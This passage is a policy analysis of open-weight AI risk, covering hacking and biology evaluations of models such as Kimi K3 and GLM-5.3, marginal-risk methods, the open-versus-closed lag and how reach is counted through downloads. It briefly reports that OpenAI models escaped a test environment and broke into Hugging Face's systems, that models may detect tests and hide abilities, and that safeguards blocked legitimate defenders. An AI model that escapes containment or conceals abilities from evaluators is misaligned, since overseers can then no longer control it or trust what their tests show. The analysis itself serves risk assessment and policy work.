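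The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliably, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives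 it initial network access.

The conclusion mentions weak defences because the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software. The network also contains a path deliberately included for the attacker to find, and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The lack of alarms matters especially for repeated attempts, because an early failure in a real network might alert the defenders, who could then stop later attempts.

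Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks in the tests. AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. This allows a fair comparison of ability, but it understates the difference in what is available to the public. An ordinary user would get less hacking help from the US models than their scores indicate, whereas Kimi K3 was tested with its safeguards in place.

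The assessment was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. CAISI scores models on a common scale of cyber ability, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

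AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other models but did not set a cutoff at which publishing the weights would be too dangerous. Kimi K3 would reach a cutoff of completing the network attack once in ten attempts, but would be well below a cutoff of more than half the attempts. The right cutoff depends on how many companies have such weak defences and how much damage an intruder could do there, which the tests don't measure.

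The Decoder offers a possible explanation for why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's closed model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about how to develop exploits. This explanation is conjecture based on an accusation, but if it is right, general benchmarks would systematically overstate the hacking ability of models trained this way.

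### Refusals and the choice of task

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology in 2026. The model's abilities were only a few months behind those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test.

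When a model refuses test requests, its low score may reflect its safeguards rather than what it could do without them. This matters more for an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. GLM-5.2's willingness to help therefore increases the risk from careless or unskilled misusers more than from determined ones, who could remove refusals themselves. Its willingness makes that step unnecessary but does not make the model more capable.

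Estimates of GLM-5.2's hacking ability agree fairly well. CAISI judged it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. But on The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

The results for its successor, GLM-5.3, vary much more with the task. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model also scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, by Z.ai's account in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the results of Irregular and Anthropic's own tests. In November the security firm A Security tested the model on purpose-built web applications with planted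 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

| Task | Tester | GLM-5.3 | A closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Finding planted flaws in web applications | A Security | 86% per run | 86% per run (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Developing working attacks | Anthropic | 12% of attempts | 14% of attempts (Mythos) |
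| Completing attacks with many stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 scenarios (GPT-6 Astra, in a similar but not identical test) |

GLM-5.3 is about level with the closed model in the first three rows and far behind in the last, where it has to keep a long attack going. The rows use different closed models, so their results are not on a single scale, and A Security tested the models inside its own software for finding flaws. Even so, a regulator worried about a wave of newly discovered flaws could reasonably view GLM-5.3 differently from one worried about autonomous break-ins.

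The Straits Times reported in late October 2026 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date. NIST estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading US systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, but the research group Epoch AI's index puts it further behind those systems than NIST does.

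A score can also overstate what a model has worked out for itself. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities in open-source code. Code that the model recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Memory of popular open-source code would also help a real attacker, so the result is still relevant to that software, but it is a weaker guide to what the model could find in a company's private code.

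### What people can do with a model

All of the tests so far have the model work alone. In a biological scenario, a person has to do the physical work, so it is more relevant to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it.

CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale's research lead described its aim as studying how much uplift a novice can get. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But accuracy shows only what help a model can offer, and measuring how much people gain from that help requires an experiment with people.

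*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. They received no training in the techniques and no protocol, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

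The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models were closed, but switching off the classifiers makes the results more relevant to open-weight models, because one of similar ability would presumably offer similar help.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling more than half the time.

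Some of the partial results favoured AI. On one basic task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

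The chat logs may explain why strong scores on biology benchmarks did not lead to a larger effect. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes on a task that required detailed analysis and choosing particular materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants who used the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them increasingly believed that AI would have helped.

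The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. A very large benefit, such as a fivefold increase in success on a typical task, looks unlikely. But a model that makes fewer mistakes on the tasks where these models failed could have a much larger effect, and the trial does not rule that out for newer models. It also does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, or a group of novices working together for a year.

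Trials are too slow to be the routine test before a release. This one ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, by which time the companies had newer models. Regulators could instead run occasional trials to learn what a given task score means for people, and then use the scores to judge new models. One trial with an uncertain result is not enough to establish that relationship.

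### Objections to test scores

One objection is that a test can show only a minimum level of ability. Evaluators try some set of prompts, tools and working methods, and record the best result. If M is the set they tried and s(m) is the score with method m, the reported figure is

max s(m), for m in M

A user who finds a better method outside M will get more out of the model. AISI acknowledges that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to optimise their performance. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, on a larger set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This result supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how capable a model would be after someone fine-tuned it for hacking.

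AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls halfway through a simulated attack because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The difference matters for open weights because users may be able to compensate for poor planning with better software around the model. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities.

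Although a test score gives only a minimum for a model's ability, it can still overestimate the harm the model would cause. Kimi K3 completed its attack on a network with no defenders, and the models in the novice trial did better on biology benchmarks than their users did in the laboratory.

Existing computer-based tests can be inexpensive to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it used as a comparison. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, which a university group could probably afford. These figures exclude the costs of staff and of building the simulated network, but evaluators can reuse the network.

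Trials on people are much more expensive. If all 153 novices had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory, and the trial would also have needed staff and materials. European Union law requires regulatory burdens to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators lack methods for deciding how much testing is proportionate, which leaves more room for value judgements and for rules that are too weak or too burdensome.

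Even with better methods, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators can at least stop developers from making that decision after seeing the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial, so they could not later replace it with the more favourable result on a single task. A regulator could similarly publish the task, the number of attempts and the cutoff before testing a model. The developer could then not move the cutoff to fit the score, although the cutoff might still be wrong.

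## Added risk over what is already available

Publishing a model may add little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. On this view, a regulator should judge a release by its marginal risk, which in terms of the earlier sum is

ΔR = R(with the release) − R(without the release)

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing an open model adds to what already exists, so it excludes any risk that would be there without the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and NTIA also organised its 2024 report around it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. A test of what a model knows would flag it as dangerous, while a comparison with a search engine might show that it adds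 little risk.

The hard part is the second term. Before a release nobody can observe either world, and afterwards nobody can observe the one without it.

### Six steps, applied to phishing

Phishing is sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords. In targeted phishing, the fraudster tailors each message to its recipient. An analyst using Kapoor and colleagues' method would take six steps.

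1. *Name the threat.* The analyst specifies the attacker, the attacker's resources and how the misuse would work. Here the attacker is a fraudster with few skills who plans the scam and has a model write the emails.

2. *Describe the existing risk.* How often do such scams succeed without open-weight models, and what do they cost the victims?

3. *Describe the existing defences.* Email services filter out suspicious messages, and operating systems warn people about dangerous files. Both can stop a scam whether a person or a model wrote the email.

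4. *Show what open-weight models add.* The analyst needs evidence that their emails get past filters more often, fool more people or cost less than what fraudsters can already produce.

5. *Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk.* Email services might adapt their filters, perhaps with the help of AI.

6. *State the uncertainty and assumptions.* One assumption might be that writing is what holds fraudsters back, when finding targets or moving the stolen money could be harder.

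A small calculation shows why it is risky to skip a step. The number of victims is

V = n × f × c

where n is the number of emails sent, f is the share that get past the filters, and c is the share of those that fool the recipient. With invented values of 1,000 emails, 20% and 3%, there are six victims. If a model writes more persuasive emails and raises c to 4.5%, there are nine. If it also lets the fraudster send 5,000 tailored emails in the same time, there are 45. But if email services respond by cutting f to 2%, the number falls to 4.5, which is fewer than at the start. A study of persuasion alone would report an increase of half and miss both of the larger effects.

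The fourth step also depends on what closed models will do. A phishing email can look like ordinary business correspondence, so the developer of a closed model may find it hard to block requests for one. If so, fraudsters can already get most of the benefit from closed models, and an open-weight model adds little. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about finding software flaws, where an attacker's request may look just like a defender's.

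### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every step. Hazell's 2023 study of targeted phishing described the threat clearly, but it included little about how well existing protections work and did not examine whether open-weight models help fraudsters get around them. A 2023 study of pandemic risk by Gopal and colleagues did not compare the models with information available online.

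An incomplete study can still be correct. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that these studies do not, on their own, show that open-weight models increase the risk to society. Because of the same gaps, the studies also can't show that the risk is low.

They also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it to be high for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and simpler AI tools had made such images possible, but open-weight models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person and then used by anyone without much skill. Judging models by marginal risk therefore doesn't always favour release. Many image models run on a laptop or phone, so restricting them is generally not feasible, although platforms can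 still act against fine-tuned copies and the images themselves.

A later trial with novices by Hong and colleagues made the comparison with the internet that the study of pandemic risk lacked, but it used closed models and its result was uncertain. It did not examine defences such as controls on materials.

Newer evidence on hacking makes the 2024 conclusion look out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of a related task, exploiting flaws that a developer has already found. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them as updates.

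Researchers ran this test, so it is not evidence of actual crime, and the summary doesn't cover how much a closed model would have helped. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The Firefox result is still a reason to re-examine that assumption and the verdict that depends on it.

### The argument from defence

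A public dispute over the fifth step began in July 2026. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The letter had 25 corporate signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it that day (Lichtenberg, 2026), and more than 270 by 3 August.

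The companies accept that nobody can control published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that open models let many teams find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia added in a blog post, quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that defenders who cannot run and adapt AI on their own infrastructure are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

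An attack in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems provides some support for this. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its attempts at reverse engineering as an attack and blocked them. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

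The companies are claiming that a release can lower an attacker's chance of success more than it raises it, which would make the marginal risk, ΔR, negative. The letter doesn't measure either effect. The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but a developer could also address this by giving verified security teams access to a closed model with fewer restrictions. That would leave out defenders who can't get verified or can't send their data to an outside company.

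The argument also works better for some harms than for others. A company can use a model to find a flaw in its own software and then repair it, but a person depicted in fake sexual images gets no comparable protection from having the image model that made them.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply a few days later. On the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, he wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Neither side offered a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

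### How far open-weight models lag

It is easier to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a closed model reached some ability in January and an open-weight model reached it in June, the lag is five months. A short lag means open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. The fourth step includes this comparison between open-weight and closed models.

Three groups published estimates in 2026.

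| | Epoch AI | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated lag | About 4 months | 4 to 7 months | About 8 months |
| Open-weight side | The best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro, as the best Chinese model |
| Other side | The best model at each earlier date | The best closed models for hacking | The best US models |
| Tests | An index that combines many benchmarks | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | Nine benchmarks in five fields, some of them not public |

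Epoch AI used a generous definition of catching up. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and found the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To test this, it resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher in its main estimate. Under the 5% rule, noisier data also make the lag look shorter, because they make it harder to show that the leading model is better.

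The groups also measure the gap from different starting points. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. On these three scores alone, Kimi K2.6 is about eight and a half months behind if the gap is measured from the release of GPT-5, but only five months behind if it is measured from when Gemini 3 Pro exceeded Kimi K2.6's score. Epoch's method resembles the second count. AISI counts from the release of the closed model that performs most similarly, as CAISI does when it compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5. CAISI's trend lines for leading US and Chinese models also show a gap of about eight months, so the starting point probably doesn't fully explain its higher figure.

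The choice of tests matters even for a single model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind. In AISI's simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. On CAISI's full set of tests, it was eight months behind. Epoch's data include no index score for V4 Pro, so Epoch's average lag of four months describes other models.

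CAISI's longer lag comes largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones. It says its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

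The estimates also disagree on the trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap it measures has narrowed. Epoch's average lag rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. AISI's estimate is more relevant than a general index to a rule about hacking, but none of the three is much use for a rule about biological weapons, because none is based on tests of the skills such an attack would require.

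A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. On Epoch's index, open-weight models were an average of 8 points behind in early 2026. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, explains for a different index that the lag shows when a closed model reached the same level, but the best closed model may have moved much further ahead since. Epoch adds that companies do not always release their most capable models, so the true lead could be larger still.

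None of the estimates measures how many attacks are attempted, how many succeed or how much damage they do. They also leave out cost, which affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with thousands of targets may find a model that is five months behind more useful if it costs about a forty-fifth as much.

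### The lag as time to prepare

The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2025 that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives society time to prepare. Closed models show which dangerous abilities are coming, so defenders can act before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. AISI makes the same argument about hacking and describes the lag, which it puts at 4 to 7 months, as a short window for defenders to use.

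The argument makes the lag useful to a regulator even if nobody can estimate the absolute risk. If defenders need P months to prepare and the lag is L months, they are exposed for

E = max(0, P − L)

months after the open-weight release. A company that needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable systems would be exposed for eight months with a four-month lag and for five with a seven-month lag. A company that can update everything in a month would have time to spare in either case. The same lag can therefore be long enough for a software company and far too short for a hospital with old equipment.

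The calculation assumes that defenders start preparing as soon as the closed model appears. Starting two months late has the same effect as shortening the lag by two months. AISI's version of the argument concerns defenders with access to the most capable closed systems, and many organisations don't have that access. Others may not recognise the danger until someone demonstrates an attack.

Preparation can also give attackers information. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build its attacks. For such flaws, the relevant window is the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' machines. A longer open-model lag would not help users who had not yet received the update.

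The lag can also change when it matters most. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos at developing working attacks but remained well behind leading closed models at long attacks, so defenders had less time to prepare for the first than for the second.

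For attackers with little money, the window may be longer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. A regulator worried about individual attackers could use that estimate instead, although people without suitable hardware can rent it.

### Small steps add up

The main objection to judging each release by what it adds is that many small additions can amount to a large one. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises risk by no more than 15% over what is already available. If each of eight successive releases raises it by 10%, all of them pass. The total risk is then

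R₈ = R₀ × 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 × R₀

or more than double what it was at the start. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so the regulator never has a reason to object.

The effect is smaller if the releases overlap, because a second model that gives attackers the same help as the first may add almost nothing. Better defences can also offset some of the growth in risk. But measuring each step separately could also understate the risk, if several small gains in ability eventually allow a novice to complete an attack that previously required training.

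Epoch AI's data show a similar pattern in general ability, though not in risk. The table lists five open-weight models in order of release.

| Model | Release | Index score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
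| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps with the previous model's, so a regulator who compared only consecutive models could have found no clear increase. But the ranges for the first and last models do not overlap. The score rose by 9.4 points in less than 11 months, which is more than the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

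One reply is to fix the baseline at a past date, such as the end of 2025, and measure every later release against it. In the example with eight releases, the first would raise risk by 10% and pass. The second would bring the total increase to 21% and fail. The limit would then cap the cumulative increase in risk, as the regulator presumably intended.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks, however. It rewards whoever publishes earliest, because the second developer loses the right to publish even if its model adds no more than the first one did. The rule also works badly once someone outside the regulator's control exceeds the limit. If a foreign developer publishes a model that takes the total to 21%, every later domestic release would fail, including one that added nothing, and blocking that release would deprive people of its benefits without making anyone safer.

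The fixed baseline also gets harder to estimate every year. By 2030, an analyst would have to reconstruct how easily criminals could have attacked a company in 2025, given the software and defences of that time. A regulator could keep a record by running the same tests every year, but the tests would cover only the harms that somebody had thought to include. Even so, a fixed baseline seems better for deciding whether total risk has become too high. A current baseline is better for deciding whether blocking one more model would help, but a regulator who uses only that baseline can't detect risk accumulating over time.

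### One release, four baselines

Even at a single date, "what is already available" can mean several things. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues named two baselines, closed models and older technologies, in the brief where they first recommended this approach, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Developers may also compare a new model with earlier open-weight models, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models in 2025.

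Kimi K3's attack on the simulated company network shows how much the choice matters. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps.

| Baseline | Steps completed on average | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| The best US closed models with safeguards on | Not measured | Possibly a lot, for people who can't get around the safeguards |
| The same models without safeguards | 28.5 | No extra ability, but privacy from the developer |
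| GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model | 11 | Six more steps |
| A search engine | None without a person doing the work | The ability to carry out much of the attack automatically |

If a regulator used the number of steps as a rough measure of risk and applied the 15% limit, Kimi K3 would fail against GLM-5.2, because it got 55% further, but pass against the closed models without safeguards, because it got 40% less far. Both comparisons are accurate, and a developer who wants to publish has a reason to prefer the second.

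A closed model with its safeguards on is harder to use as a baseline, because the result depends on the attacker. Suppose the safeguards completely stop some attackers and don't hinder the rest. If b is the share who can get around them, the average attacker gets b × 28.5 steps from the closed model. This equals Kimi K3's 17 steps when b is about 60%. If b is lower, Kimi K3 helps the average attacker more than the closed model does. The calculation is crude, since real safeguards also slow people down without stopping them, but it shows what a regulator would need to measure. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

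That share can change after release. CBS News reported that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Measures like these can reduce b for a closed model, but Moonshot can't ban anyone who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

The best baseline for a release decision is therefore whatever the attackers of concern could already use. A skilled criminal group may be able to bypass a closed model's safeguards, while a novice is more likely to use an earlier open-weight model or a closed model that refuses the most dangerous requests. As with test cutoffs, a regulator should name these attackers before seeing the results.

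A baseline of closed models can also disappear. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, attackers lost access along with everyone else. If a regulator had approved an open-weight model because those two already offered the same help, its copies would have remained available after the reason for approving it was gone.

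## Spread and use after release

Some people judge a model more by how many people have it and what they do with it than by what it can do in a test. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues list downstream impact, measured in users, alongside training compute as a possible basis for policy thresholds.

In the earlier sum, reach affects aₕ, the chance that somebody attempts harm h with the model. Suppose each of n users has the same small, independent chance p of attempting it. Then

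aₕ = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, aₕ is about 1% with 10,000 users, 63% with a million and almost 100% with ten million. For a harm that takes only one attacker, spreading the model beyond ten million users makes little difference. The damage from fraud, however, keeps growing because each extra fraudster finds extra victims.

Using download counts to measure risk wrongly assumes that all users are alike. Someone planning a serious attack will look for the most useful model, whether or not it is popular, so a model with few downloads can still reach the users of most concern.

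### Counting users in EU law

*Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act lists criteria by which the European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. They include the number of registered end users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Passing that number doesn't by itself decide whether the model poses systemic risk, because the Act calls for an overall assessment of the criteria.

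This works for a closed model, whose developer has a list of customers. But people can usually download open weights without registering. Some developers, such as Meta with Llama, first make people accept conditions or share their details, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models account for only a little over 3.6% of downloads. Hosting companies have registered customers, but each sees only its own. If 30 of them each serve the same model to 500 different businesses, the model has 15,000 business users, and the developer may not know about any of them.

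In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to add up these users. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, which published it in a collection meant to inform work under the Act. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which excludes those who only read its output. Under their proposal, every organisation that serves a model to many people would report each month how many users had made more than a set number of requests. Organisations would count registered users, or internet addresses where that isn't possible, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. They expect the duty to report to start at thousands of users, which would cover hundreds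 of organisations. They suggest that reach might matter for systemic risk only when it is in the millions.

Someone who uses the same model through three hosts would count three times, though Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. They leave out people who run a model only for themselves because they think there are too few to affect a threshold in the millions. That is reasonable for the harms they have in mind, such as a political bias that barely matters in one conversation but adds up over millions. They write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". For a biological attack, however, the people they leave out could matter most.

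Röttger and colleagues also reject surveys and download counts. People often don't know which version of a model they are using, and download counts can't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. But their reporting system is only a proposal, and they leave open whether the Act would allow it. For now, outsiders have to rely on public traces.

### What a download stands for

Hugging Face is the main public source of open weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models there between November 2023 and March 2026. It counted any request to the servers that hold a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records and counted at most one download per user per day. They found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds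 between June 2020 and August 2025. The two totals are similar, but they cover different models and periods and count downloads differently.

Automated software can inflate download counts without adding any users. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. To remove such traffic, they also produced figures that count only downloads of models less than a year old. These figures also exclude downloads by people who still use older models.

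An organisation can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. The number of users is therefore

U = (D / r) × m

where D is the number of downloads, r is the average number of downloads by each person or organisation that holds a copy, and m is the average number of people each of them serves. The table uses invented values to show what 10,000 downloads could mean.

| Who downloads the model | Downloads each (r) | People served by each (m) | Users |
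|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams with automated tests | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| Hobbyists | 2 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Companies that build it into a product | 1 | 2,000 | 20 million |

Counting at most one download per user per day reduces the overcount for the software teams. If each team's 500 downloads fall on 50 different days, the total drops from 10,000 to 1,000, which is still ten times the number of people. The count for the companies in the last row is far too low, and this rule doesn't correct it.

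Compressed copies also make download counts harder to interpret. Repackagers take a popular model, store its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and publish the result on their own page. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Suppose that ten repackagers each download a model once and 1,000 people then download from each of them. The original page shows ten downloads for 10,000 users. If every user tries three levels of compression, the copies together show 30,000 downloads. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit these downloads to the original model, which corrects the undercount on its page but still counts the same user several times.

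Raw download counts also favour small models, which take little compute to run and are common in automated tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. A download threshold would therefore mostly catch models that are less likely to have the most dangerous abilities. A fixed threshold would also go out of date, because total downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026.

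### Other traces of use

Derived models show that people have done more than download the weights. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, and Lambert and Brand use these labels to build family trees of models. Lambert and Brand exclude plain repackaging and models with five or fewer downloads. Their count of derived models misses those that people fine-tune privately or upload without a label, and one person can inflate it by uploading many near-identical versions. Spam caused most of a spike in the count in June 2024, despite these exclusions.

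Counting a model's descendants also doesn't show what they are for. A version adapted for Portuguese legal documents counts the same as one that no longer refuses dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

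Hosting companies can count the tokens that a model processes. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives people access to models on many hosts. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the company had 27.2% of the tokens processed by leading open models, without a matching rise in downloads. Llama's recorded share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model was among the ten most used, the only models for which OpenRouter supplied data. Llama was still second in total downloads in March 2026.

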